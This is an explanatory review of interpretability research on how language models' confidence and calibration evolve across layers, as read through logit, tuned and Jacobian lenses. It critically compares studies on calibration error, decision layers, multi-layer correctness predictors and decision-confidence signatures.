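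Even if the lenses agree on answer A, they could give it very different probabilities, since a fitted correction can rescale the logits and normalisation also affects how certain a reading looks. Comparing confidence therefore means comparing the probabilities as well as the top answers. If the tuned lens matches the final output closely, one can at least treat its probability for A as an early estimate of the answer probability. A Jacobian reading doesn't have that meaning, even when it is sharply peaked.

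The lens can also be used to look for doubt directly, rather than through the answer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to find directions for words of uncertainty and subtracted those for words of certainty. They treat the resulting signal as distinct from the spread of the model's output probabilities, and combine the two into one score. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this score separated reliable answers from unreliable ones better than established methods did. Pushing the model along the doubt directions could make its responses hesitant even on simple questions. A layer could therefore give A a high probability under every lens and still have a strong component along "doubtful".

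Even if different lenses agreed completely on the probability, that would not make it a good guide to correctness. If the model is overconfident, a perfect tuned lens reproduces that overconfidence.

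## Accuracy settles before confidence in multiple-choice tests

A model's last layers can change its confidence a great deal after its accuracy has stopped improving. Joshi and colleagues found this by applying the plain lens to every layer of four open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then computing accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) as if each layer were the output. Accuracy levelled off well before the last layer in most of the models, while ECE got somewhat worse and then improved sharply. The researchers call this improvement a "confidence correction phase" and argue that models regulate confidence separately from their choice of answer. The pattern is clear on MMLU, but the evidence for a separate mechanism is much weaker.

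### Phi-2, layer by layer

Each prompt gives a question and four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The lens reads the vector at the last token, where the model is about to produce a letter. The table shows results for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with layers numbered 0 to 31, on 3,018 science and mathematics questions.

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.4% | 91.7% | 70.3% |
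| 22 | 21.5% | 96.3% | 74.8% |
| 23 | 32.2% | 75.9% | 43.7% |
| 24 | 39.8% | 74.4% | 34.6% |
| 26 | 43.6% | 72.5% | 28.9% |
| 28 | 44.2% | 77.2% | 33.0% |
| 29 | 43.9% | 71.6% | 27.7% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| 31 | 44.6% | 50.4% | 5.9% |

At layer 22, the reading is right less often than a random guess, yet its average confidence is 96%. Accuracy hardly changes between layers 20 and 22, as one would expect if the reading favoured the same letter on nearly every question. Accuracy then doubles by layer 26 and stays between 42.8% and 45.2% in later layers. Over those layers, ECE rises by about 4 points up to layer 28, then falls by 27 points, with more than half of that fall in the last layer. The peak at layer 28 is a small second peak, since ECE was far higher before accuracy rose.

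In every row, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy to within a tenth of a point, which happens when a reading is overconfident in practically every bin. The late "correction" is therefore a fall in average confidence from 77% to 50%. Halving the logits would produce the same fall on a question with one leading option and three equally unlikely alternatives.

Small differences in these values mean little. For Phi-2 on the humanities questions, Joshi and colleagues report a final ECE of 3.5% with 47.5% accuracy in one place and 8.5% with 49.0% accuracy in another, and they don't explain the difference.

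### Other models and other questions

The other three models also became better calibrated in their last few layers. The layer numbers below come from Joshi and colleagues' descriptions of their curves, and the final values are ranges over four groups of MMLU subjects.

| Model | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls | Final accuracy | Final ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 26 | 26–28 | 28–31 | 45–63% | 2.6–8.5% |
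| Llama-3-8B | layer 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 | 49–67% | 1.6–2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | layer 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 | 48–68% | 2.6–7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | layer 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 | 31–43% | 2.5–7.7% |

The gap is clearest in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy stops rising eight layers before ECE starts to rise. In Llama-2-7B, ECE starts to rise while accuracy is still improving, so this model provides only weak evidence that accuracy settles first.

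On four other benchmarks, all with two options per question, the pattern is harder to find. Phi-2's accuracy improves gradually up to about layer 28, so any change in ECE could be due to better answers alone. The last layers also do not always produce good calibration. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B finished with an accuracy of 48.6%, no better than guessing, and an ECE of 30.3%.

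### Counting the whole vocabulary or only the options

The meaning of these curves depends on which tokens count towards confidence. Suppose a middle-layer reading on a two-option question gives "the" a probability of 0.60, A 0.03 and B 0.01. Over the whole vocabulary, the top token is "the", so the reading is wrong with a confidence of 0.60. If only A and B count, the top token is A, with a confidence of 0.03 / 0.04, or 0.75, and the reading may well be right.

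Joshi and colleagues' formal definition uses the whole vocabulary, but their appendix describes taking the probabilities of the option letters. Their results fit the appendix better, because the earliest layers score about 25%. Those layers would score close to zero if their top predictions were ordinary words rather than option letters.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with A and B as the possible answers. When they repeated the analysis with the whole-vocabulary definition, accuracy in the 32-layer models stayed near zero until about layer 22. Under this definition, accuracy rises both because the letters become more probable than ordinary words and because the right letter becomes more probable than the wrong one. Counting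 only the options isolates the second change, but it also makes tiny probabilities look like confident choices.

Singh and colleagues compared the two definitions at the last layer, where they mostly agreed. For Llama-3-8B on LUN, one of three collections of articles, ECE was 1.6% over the whole vocabulary and 2.1% over the two options. For Mistral-7B on the same articles, the values were 4.8% and 10.1%. Differences of this size are too small to overturn their main results, which are changes of 20 points or more, but they can reverse the sign of a small effect. For example, rewriting articles in a sober style lowered Llama's ECE on LUN by 1.6 points under one definition and raised it by 0.7 under the other. Agreement at the last layer is also weak evidence of agreement in the middle layers, where the top token is often not an answer letter.

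### A correction that doesn't notice errors

Singh and colleagues found the late rise and fall in ECE in all nine combinations of model and collection. How far ECE fell depended on the collection. On LUN, Llama finished with an accuracy of 86.9% and an ECE of 1.6%. On the harder GossipCop collection, the three models had an accuracy of about 60% and a final ECE between 17% and 29%.

They then tested the models on articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten without changing whether they were true. GPT-3.5 rewrote fake stories in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and real ones in the style of a tabloid. Averaged over four versions of this attack, Llama's accuracy on LUN fell from 87% to about 49%, and its ECE rose from 1.6% to 33.5%. Under the most damaging version, every model did worse than chance on every collection.

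Singh and colleagues interpret this as the attack breaking the model's self-correction. Their figures for Llama on LUN suggest instead that the output's confidence was far too high because accuracy had collapsed. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence fell slightly, from at least 85% on the original articles to at most about 82% on the rewritten ones.

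The last layers may lower confidence to a level that suits ordinary articles, whether or not the particular answer is right. This is a simpler explanation than the one suggested by the term "correction", which implies that these layers detect mistakes. Training could produce this effect without any check on individual answers. The model would then be well calibrated on familiar material and poorly calibrated on articles written to mislead.

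The damage also depended on style. In a separate test, sensational or emotional rewrites raised ECE by 22 to 40 points, while sober ones changed it by 10 points at most. However, one model wrote all the rewrites. Singh and colleagues also did not test the models on an unrelated task using the same texts, so the models may handle this kind of text badly on any task.

### Removing the unembedding's weakest directions

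Joshi and colleagues also looked for the source of the late change in confidence. One candidate was a set of directions in the residual stream along which changes have almost no direct effect on the logits. Earlier research on "entropy neurons" had suggested that models use these directions to adjust confidence. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix identifies them by giving each direction a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies a vector along it. In Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, the smallest 5% of singular values drop off sharply.

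To test this, they rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values and repeated the lens readings. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE moved slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down, and the calibration error in the worst bin fluctuated more. They conclude that these directions have a small, secondary effect.

That conclusion is hard to draw from this test because the test edits a matrix that acts only after normalisation. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, 3 and 4, and the unembedding uses only the first. RMSNorm divides both by their root mean square, 3.54, so the unembedding receives 0.85. If a layer raises the second number to 10, the divisor becomes 7.38 and the unembedding receives 0.41. This roughly halves every logit and so changes the model's confidence, even though the second number doesn't contribute directly to any logit.

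Deleting the second direction from the unembedding would change neither result, because that direction already had no direct effect on the logits. So a direction could control confidence through normalisation and still appear unimportant in Joshi and colleagues' test. Removing it from the residual stream before normalisation would be more informative.

### Adding the last layers' updates

The second intervention acts on the residual stream itself. Joshi and colleagues took the updates from Phi-2's last three layers, scaled each to length 1, and averaged them:

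c_i = (h_i − h_(i−1)) / ‖h_i − h_(i−1)‖

ĉ = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3

They call ĉ the calibration direction. Adding a small positive multiple of it to the stream, so that h_i becomes h_i + ηĉ, lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. They computed the direction from humanities questions, but it also worked on the other three groups of MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

Attempts to find and apply similar directions in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent results, even though all three show the late fall in ECE. It is also somewhat unclear how Joshi and colleagues obtained ĉ, since the appendix describes using linear probes aligned with calibration error instead of averaging updates. They say the evidence for a calibration subspace is weak and present the work as a first step.

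The formula doesn't guarantee that the direction isolates confidence. An update from layer 30 includes everything that layer does, such as favouring particular letters or preparing the format of the answer. Averaging three updates keeps whatever they have in common, which may be confidence but could include much else.

The success in Phi-2 also follows partly from how the intervention is constructed. Without any intervention, the last three layers reduce ECE on the science and mathematics questions from 33.0% to 5.9% while accuracy stays the same. Adding their typical update at layer 28 moves the stream towards its final state, so one would expect the reading there to look more like the output even if Phi-2 had no separate mechanism for confidence. Improving the final output with the same direction would be a more demanding test, since much less error is left to remove there.

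Results on TruthfulQA suggest that the direction does more than lower confidence. Joshi and colleagues describe readings on that benchmark as persistently underconfident, particularly in earlier layers, whereas the MMLU readings are overconfident. If accuracy stays the same, lowering ECE requires less confidence on MMLU and more on TruthfulQA. The direction apparently lowered ECE on both, which would make sense if it pulls readings towards the final output.

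### Cheaper explanations for the lower ECE

Temperature scaling is the obvious comparison. Phi-2's readings on the science and mathematics questions are overconfident almost everywhere, and a single temperature handles that kind of error well. For a question with one leading option and three equally likely others, dividing the logits by about 2.7 would lower a confidence of 77.2% to 44.2%, the accuracy at layer 28. A fitted temperature would leave some error because questions vary, but it would probably remove most of it. Joshi and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether their direction does anything that a temperature could not.

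They don't report a test with random directions either. A random vector of the same length would probably have little consistent effect on which letter has the highest logit, but it would usually make the stream longer. Normalisation would then shrink everything else, including the differences between the options' logits. In an overconfident model, that alone would lower ECE until confidence fell to the level of accuracy. The size of the effect depends on η and the length of the stream, so only an experiment could show whether ĉ works better than an arbitrary vector.

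Finally, a count of the individual answers that changed is missing. Unlike a temperature, a fixed vector can favour some letters over others, so correct answers gained and lost could cancel out in overall accuracy. The intervention shows that ECE can fall while accuracy holds steady, but it doesn't show that Phi-2 kept the same answers.

### When the order of the options settles

The same uncertainty affects the unmodified model. Phi-2's accuracy is 44.2% at layer 28 and 44.6% at layer 31, but individual answers could still change in both directions between those layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, come closer to tracking individual answers. They used the plain lens to rank four option letters at every layer and followed the option that eventually came first. The "hard decision layer" is the one where this option's average rank improves most over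 the previous layer.

Every model must have a layer where the rank of its eventual answer improves most, so finding this "decision layer" isn't evidence of a sudden decision. How much is settled by then matters more, and it differs between models. In Qwen3-4B, the decision layer is the 25th of 36. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the average rank of the eventual answer improves there from 2.42 to 1.01, so almost every answer is in place with about a third of the network left. Accuracy rises from 26% before that layer to 87% at it, and is 86% at the output.

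In Llama-3.1-8B, the decision layer is usually the 18th of 32. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model's final answer has an average rank of 1.97 at that layer. Since the worst possible rank is 4, another option must still have ranked first on at least 33 of the 100 questions. Accuracy later rises from 45% to 59%. "Commitment" reasonably describes what happens in Qwen, but in Llama the later layers still change many answers.

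In a plain-lens reading, an answer can also seem to settle later merely because of how the options are labelled. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on a science benchmark was 57% at the decision layer and 77% at the output. With letters, it was 70% and 72%.

This study measures only the order of the options, so it provides no information about confidence. It also used only 100 questions per benchmark, so each accuracy has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

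### Languages in which an earlier layer does better

The results of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, seem to contradict those of Joshi and colleagues. They tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mainly on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 15 languages. Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% in the other languages. Calibration in English was best at the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from around layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse.

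Zhou and colleagues measure confidence differently. They take the model's answer at the last layer, record the probability each earlier layer assigns to it, and compare that probability with whether the answer is correct. Accuracy is therefore the same at every layer, even if a middle layer favors a better or worse answer.

Under this definition, a layer can score well merely because its average confidence happens to match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right, and the average probability of its final answer is 0.1 at layer 20, 0.4 at layer 26 and 0.7 at layer 32. ECE may be lowest at layer 26 only because the average probability there equals the accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' test on mathematical word problems provides an extreme example. Llama 3 solved 18% of the problems in Bengali, so a constant confidence of 0.18 would have given an ECE of zero. One of the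 confidence measures had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer but only 1.6% at layer 23.

AUROC helps separate the two possibilities because it depends on how confidence ranks the questions, not on its overall level. On held-out MMMLU questions, using the best single layer of Llama 3 lowered ECE from 22.4% to 14.3% and raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.71. Averaging all the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer raised AUROC to 0.74. The middle layers therefore seem to contain information about correctness that the last layer's probability lacks.

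By contrast, in the multilingual model Aya, AUROC fell slightly at the best middle layer, from 0.68 to 0.67, even though ECE improved from 24.4% to 17.6%. Temperature scaling at the last layer lowered ECE more, to 15.4%, and left AUROC unchanged. Aya was overconfident in every language, so most of the improvement in ECE probably came from lowering its confidence, not from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

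Temperature scaling did not help Llama 3. On MMMLU its average confidence was 36%, only 7 points below its accuracy of 43%, but its ECE was about 22%. Its confidence must have been too high on some groups of questions and too low on others, and one temperature for all languages can't correct both. Zhou and colleagues' best method chooses a set of layers for each language, averages their probabilities, and keeps the last layer's answers. It reduced Llama 3's ECE to 6.0%, or to 4.3% with a temperature fitted to each language. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, choosing layers by language lowered ECE from 23.5% to 6.1%.

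An earlier workshop version of *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) includes an experiment that almost reverses Joshi and colleagues' intervention. It moved Llama 3's last-layer vector part of the way back towards the vector from the best-calibrated layer, undoing some of the late updates. This lowered ECE from 22.3% to 17.1% on MMMLU, which covers many languages, whereas Joshi and colleagues improved Phi-2's calibration in English by adding late updates. The experiments used different models, and the workshop version used each question's own updates instead of a fixed average, but the results still show that late updates don't always improve calibration.

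### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from scoring different things.

| Study | Answer scored at a middle layer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | that layer's top option | its probability, apparently among the options |
| Singh and colleagues | that layer's top token | its probability in the whole vocabulary |
| Zhou and colleagues | the last layer's answer | the probability the middle layer gives it |
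| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | that layer's top option | none, only the order of the options |

The ranking of the options can settle at an early layer while their probabilities keep changing, so an early decision layer is compatible with a late fall in confidence. The English and multilingual results may also be compatible. Llama 3 tends to be underconfident outside English, so a late fall in confidence that is the right size for English might be too large for other languages. Neither study tests this. Zhou and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training mostly on English adapts the last layer to English at the expense of other languages.

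Zhou and colleagues report that Llama 3's calibration in English improves steadily with depth, while Joshi and colleagues find that it worsens between layers 25 and 28. The workshop version also reports a steady improvement, even though it scored each layer's own top token, so the choice of which answer to score probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The prompts, the tokens counted and normalisation may also matter. Zhou and colleagues leave normalisation out of their formula.

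The other discrepancy concerns accuracy in Llama models. Joshi and colleagues describe only minor changes in Llama-3-8B's accuracy after layer 17. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that Llama-3.1-8B gained 14 to 17 points after the same layer (their layer 18, because they count from 1) on three of their four benchmarks. The models and questions differ, but accuracy evidently does not always settle by layer 17 in Llama models.

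### Whether a model acts on its middle-layer confidence

None of these studies shows that a model uses the confidence that the lens finds in its middle layers. When Phi-2 answers a question, layer 28 passes its vector to layer 29, and the model applies the unembedding only after the final layer. The 77% figure comes from a researcher applying the unembedding early, at layer 28. A tuned lens at that layer is trained to approximate the final output, so it would probably give a much lower average confidence. If it did, the overconfidence at layer 28 would come largely from the mismatch between that layer and the unembedding.

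Joshi and colleagues mention a result from image classifiers that supports this caution. Wang and Zhang trained a separate classifier on each layer and found the opposite pattern, in which calibration was best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. Joshi and colleagues point to differences in the type of network and the method of reading it. They prefer the plain lens because it needs no extra training, but that doesn't mean the network uses the lens's probabilities.

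Middle-layer calibration matters in practice when a system saves computation by stopping early and using the lens reading at a middle layer as its output. If Phi-2 stopped at layer 28 on the science and mathematics questions, it would be about as accurate as the full model, but it would give its answers an average probability of 77% while getting only 44% of them right.

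## Whether readings across layers predict a right answer

The sequence of readings across layers might predict a right answer better than a single confident reading, which can be wrong. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with a final probability of 0.8, but one answer leads from layer 12 onwards and the other only from layer 30. It seems natural to trust the first answer more. Researchers have tested this idea and found that the layer at which an answer settles is a weak predictor of correctness. Methods that combine readings from many layers do better, though it isn't easy to tell how much of their success comes from the layers.

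### When the answer settles

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured the settling point as prediction depth, a term from research on image classifiers. It is the earliest layer at which the top option matches the final answer and stays on top in every later layer. If the top options at six successive layers are B, A, B, A, A and A, the prediction depth is 4, because A's lead at layer 2 is lost at layer 3.

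They used the tuned lens on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets. Some datasets have several versions, so there are 17 question sets and 85 pairs of a model and a question set. For each pair, they computed the correlation between prediction depth and getting the answer wrong.

The correlation was positive in 81 of the 85 pairs, so wrong answers tend to settle later, but the tendency is weak. The highest correlation was 0.484. Kim and colleagues write that 80% of the correlations were below 0.3, but in their table 58 of the 85 are, or 68%.

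A correlation of 0.3 between settling late and being wrong is too weak to judge a single answer reliably. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 160 right, and half of the 200 answers settle late. With that correlation, 32 of the 40 wrong answers settle late, but so do 68 of the 160 right ones, so a late answer is still right about two times in three. Someone who rejected every late answer would judge 124 of the 200 correctly, fewer than the 160 they would get by accepting every answer. Prediction depth could still help a person with time to check only half of the answers, since the late half contains most of the errors.

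In each model, the average probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong, but it levelled off lower when the answer was wrong. This suggests that the probability after the jump separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly than the timing of the jump does. That probability can already be read at the last layer, as the model's answer probability.

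The layers at which right and wrong answers settled differed more on datasets where the model's accuracy was further above chance, a trend that was statistically significant in two of the five models. Kim and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is that when a model is close to chance, many of its right answers are lucky guesses, which should settle at the same layer as unlucky guesses.

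Other work suggests that settling on an answer depends more on the model than on the question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found the same "decision layer" in Qwen3-4B on all four of their benchmarks, even though these varied greatly in difficulty. On the hardest benchmark, the eventual answer already had an average rank of 1.05 at that layer, so the model had settled on nearly all of its answers. Only 41% of its final answers on that benchmark were correct.

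Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found something similar inside longer calculations. They studied the moment when a model writes a plus or minus sign while calculating a matrix determinant, and used the plain lens to track how far the chosen sign led the other. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of the wrong signs. In four of the models, it peaked just as late for right signs. In the fifth, Gemma-3-27B, it peaked late for only 36% of right signs, so a late peak would have been some warning of an error. On a second task, integration by parts, the lead peaked late for 94% of Gemma's right signs, so a late peak no longer gave that warning.

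### Methods that combine many layers

A classifier can use much more than the settling point. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) tried this on tool calls, the commands a model writes for other software, such as a search or a file deletion. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether answers to factual questions were right. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) proposed EAGLE, which averages the model's rating of its own answer over several layers, without a trained classifier. All three papers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

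| Method | Test | Labelled examples | Measure | Best baseline | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | tool calls | 1,500 for training | average utility | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| LLM Microscope | TriviaQA | about 5,200 for training | AUROC | 0.783 | 0.790 |
| LLM Microscope | MMLU | 14,042 for training | AUROC | 0.590 | 0.798 |
| EAGLE | average of three datasets | for tuning only | AUROC | 0.605 | 0.616 |
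| EAGLE | average of three datasets | for tuning only | ECE | 12.6% | 3.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. For MICE, the best baseline is the model's own final probability after recalibration on the same 1,500 examples. For LLM Microscope, it is the model's stated confidence, which is much easier to beat on MMLU. EAGLE's baselines include agreement among several sampled answers and asking the model whether its answer is true.

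#### MICE

MICE applies the plain lens at every layer and takes the top token at each position, which gives one string per layer. Strings from early layers are mostly gibberish, and later ones look increasingly like the final command. A separate language model scores how similar each string is to the final command. These scores and the command's final probability go into a classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). The classifier learns to predict whether the command is correct, meaning identical to the reference answer.

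Utility measures how well someone would do by acting on the resulting confidence. Executing a right call earns 1, executing a wrong one costs c, and doing nothing earns 0. The best policy is to execute when confidence exceeds

c / (1 + c)

so a penalty of 9 requires a confidence of 0.9. The table gives the average utility over all such thresholds. A perfect estimator would score as high as the share of right calls, which the results at low risk suggest was about 0.42 for this model. MICE's 0.144 is therefore an improvement on 0.118 but a long way from perfect. Its calibration was no better than that of the recalibrated final probability.

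Removing parts of the input helps separate the lens's contribution from the classifier's. A logistic regression given only the final probability scored 0.120, and adding all the layer similarities raised this only to 0.125. The random forest scored 0.003 with the final probability alone, 0.129 with the similarities alone and 0.144 with both. The 0.003 probably arose because the forest overfitted noise in the training examples, so the fairest comparison is between its 0.144 and the regression's 0.120. The layers seem to add information, but extracting most of it required a flexible classifier and labelled data.

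That classifier's performance also depended partly on having examples of the tools in its training data. When Subramani and colleagues left one tool out of training and tested on it, MICE did no better than the recalibrated probability, although the recalibration had used examples from every tool.

The classifiers' learned weights showed no clear pattern to support the researchers' expectation that a command that took shape gradually would be more trustworthy than one that changed drastically in the last few layers. The final probability was the most important input, with two to three times the weight of any other.

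#### LLM Microscope

Liu and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether a model's answer was right. Its inputs from each layer included the entropy of the lens reading, the rank and probability of the token the model eventually wrote, and whether that token was among the most probable ones. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the forest's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.71 and 0.94 on MMLU.

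The forest's gain over stated confidence varied greatly between models. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B's ratings of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.51, and asking for a rating before the answer raised this only to 0.58, while the forest reached 0.85. Llama-3-8B's ratings were almost as good as the forest, and they predicted whether an answer was right slightly more accurately, at 78.9% against the forest's 78.2%.

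The lens may not be essential. Replacing the plain lens with the tuned lens made little difference. Liu and colleagues also trained forests on the raw vector from a single layer at the first token of the answer, and report that these did nearly as well. Their accuracy was close, but their AUROC was often much lower, for example 0.63 against 0.85 for Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA. This gap doesn't show that the lens adds anything, because the lens features came from every layer and position, not just one. A forest may also do poorly with thousands of raw coordinates when each carries only a little of the signal.

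Entropy and cross-entropy at the last layer were the most important features, yet a forest trained on all the other layers had a higher AUROC than one trained on the last layer alone. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that AUROC improved in Llama 3's middle layers on multilingual questions. In both cases, working out how to use the extra information required an answer key.

#### EAGLE

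EAGLE shows the model its own answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 9. At the position where the model is about to write the rating, the plain lens gives a logit for each digit at each layer. EAGLE averages these logits over the last few layers, applies softmax to the ten digits, and calculates the expected rating. If the softmax puts half the probability on 9 and half on 5, the expected rating is 7 out of 9, or 0.78.

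EAGLE's large gains are in calibration. On TriviaQA, taking Llama-3-8B's most likely rating at the last layer gave an ECE of 27.9%. Using the expected rating lowered it to 18.8%, and averaging over layers lowered it to 1.7%. Averaging logits from layers that disagree tends to flatten the distribution, much as a temperature does, but Xiao and colleagues don't compare EAGLE with a temperature fitted to the held-out questions they used for tuning.

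AUROC improved much less, by 1 to 2 points on average in the two smaller models and by 4 to 7 points in the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models. In an extreme case, Llama-3-8B on MMLU, EAGLE's ECE was almost perfect at 0.4%, but its AUROC was 0.55, close to chance.

A score that ranks answers only modestly well can still be useful. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write five answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest EAGLE score. Accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 71.3% for the first answer. The model was unchanged, so the improvement came from choosing among its answers. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote, which might also have helped.

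#### How much internal access adds

For models that write out their reasoning, *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUROC of at most 0.765 for lens features taken at the boundaries between steps, and better results for features describing how the model's vectors move from one step to the next. Access to the internals doesn't always help, however. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a probe on the post-answer vectors predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as the three output-level confidence signals combined.

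### What the answer margin represents

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined why the logits of the last layer, which contributes so much to these predictors, carry any information about correctness. They used statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct, given the observer's internal evidence.

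In the standard version, a stimulus favours one of two options with a strength Δ, which is positive for A and negative for B. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

d = Δ + noise

The sign of d determines the choice. The further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be correct. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difference between the two answers' logits behaves like d. The size of this difference is the answer margin. They looked for four signatures:

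1. The model chooses A more often as the stimulus favours A more strongly.
2. The logit difference itself moves towards A as the stimulus does.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, answers with a larger margin are more often right.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, the margin rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones.

The two lines in the fourth signature spread apart from a common point as strength increases, a shape known as the folded X. Errors become less confident on easier problems because noise can only narrowly overcome strong evidence. Suppose the noise is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 4. At a strength of 1, d ranges from −3 to 5, and its average size is 1.5 on wrong choices (where d is below zero) and 2.5 on right ones. At a strength of 3, d ranges from −1 to 7, and the average size falls to 0.5 on wrong choices and rises to 3.5 on right ones.

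A language model without random sampling gives the same logits every time for the same image. To imitate noise, Kumaran and colleagues made many images of equal strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a shape. They asked the vision version of Qwen 2.5 7B which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was angular or round.

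All four signatures appeared in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the margin rose with stimulus strength on right answers (slope +8.08) and fell on wrong ones (slope −1.11). Stimulus strength alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.864, the margin alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The margin therefore contains information about each trial beyond its difficulty. Results were similar in two Gemma models and in Gemini Flash 3, except that when Gemma 3 12B compared contrasts, the margin on wrong answers stayed flat as stimulus strength increased instead of falling.

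In the task closest to ordinary factual questions, Qwen had to pick which of two cities has the larger population, and it was right 61.8% of the time. The third and fourth signatures held, but the margin's AUROC was only 0.59. So a margin can have the structure the theory predicts and still be a poor guide to whether individual answers are right. The reason here is presumably that the model's memory of city sizes is poor.

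In a further test on the contrast task, Qwen was instructed to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers. Accuracy on the rest was 99.95%, up from 92.2% overall, because Qwen gave fewer answers; no individual answer improved. The margin predicted which answers it would withhold with an AUROC of 0.840. The withheld answers were 91.2% correct, so Qwen was far more cautious than its instructions required.

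### Where the signatures break down

The pattern was less complete for questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Kumaran and colleagues blurred the images to varying degrees and asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 to compare the numbers of two kinds of object or say whether an object was present. The first two signatures don't apply directly, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. The third held, and using the margin along with the amount of blur to predict correctness raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 over blur alone. The folded X did not appear. On wrong answers, the margin stayed roughly flat as images became clearer in three of the four combinations of model and task, and rose slightly when Qwen compared numbers of objects.

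Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this neither confirms nor refutes their account, since nobody knows how blur affects the evidence inside the model. In *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) show that the folded X follows only if the observer has no reliable information about how hard each trial is. An observer who can judge the difficulty should become more confident on clearer stimuli even when wrong. A model may well be able to detect blur, and if it can, a flat or rising line for errors would be compatible with sensible confidence.

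Finding a folded X doesn't show which calculation produced the confidence either. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, seven different rules for computing confidence all reproduced the pattern, including entropy and the difference between the top two options. The signatures make it plausible that the margin reflects the evidence behind a choice, but they reveal little about the confidence a model reports when asked. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, GPT-4's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did, and how well they did so changed with the format of the question.

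### From prediction to intervention

Increasing a model's margins need not make it more accurate, even if large margins go with right answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, each with two options, A and B. On 100 of them it has weak evidence, its margin is 1, and it gets 60 right. On the other 100 it has strong evidence, its margin is 3, and it gets 90 right. The margin predicts correctness here because the evidence determines both the margin and the chance of being right.

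Now an experimenter triples the margin on the weak questions without changing which option leads. Every answer stays the same, so the model still gets 60 of them right:

P(right | margin observed to be 3) = 0.9

P(right | margin set to 3) = 0.6, for the weak questions

The edit produces the margin that usually comes with strong evidence without adding any evidence. It also makes the margin a worse predictor of correctness, because both groups now have a margin of 3 and their combined accuracy is only 75%.

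Pushing the logits towards one option is no better. Suppose the model chose A on 50 of the weak questions and B on the other 50, and was right on 30 of each. Adding 2 to the logit of A turns all the B answers into A. This corrects the 20 wrong ones but makes the 30 right ones wrong, so the model now gets 50 of the 100 right, down from 60 and the same as guessing. An edit that changes answers can therefore lower accuracy when it doesn't depend on which answers are wrong.

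The exception is when the model uses its evidence badly. In the circle task, Qwen was biased against answering that the lower circle was larger. When the circles were the same size, it would have given that answer only about 12.5% of the time. A constant push toward that answer could correct some errors without adding any information about the circles. But to choose the push's direction and size, the experimenter has to know about the bias from something other than the answer being edited.

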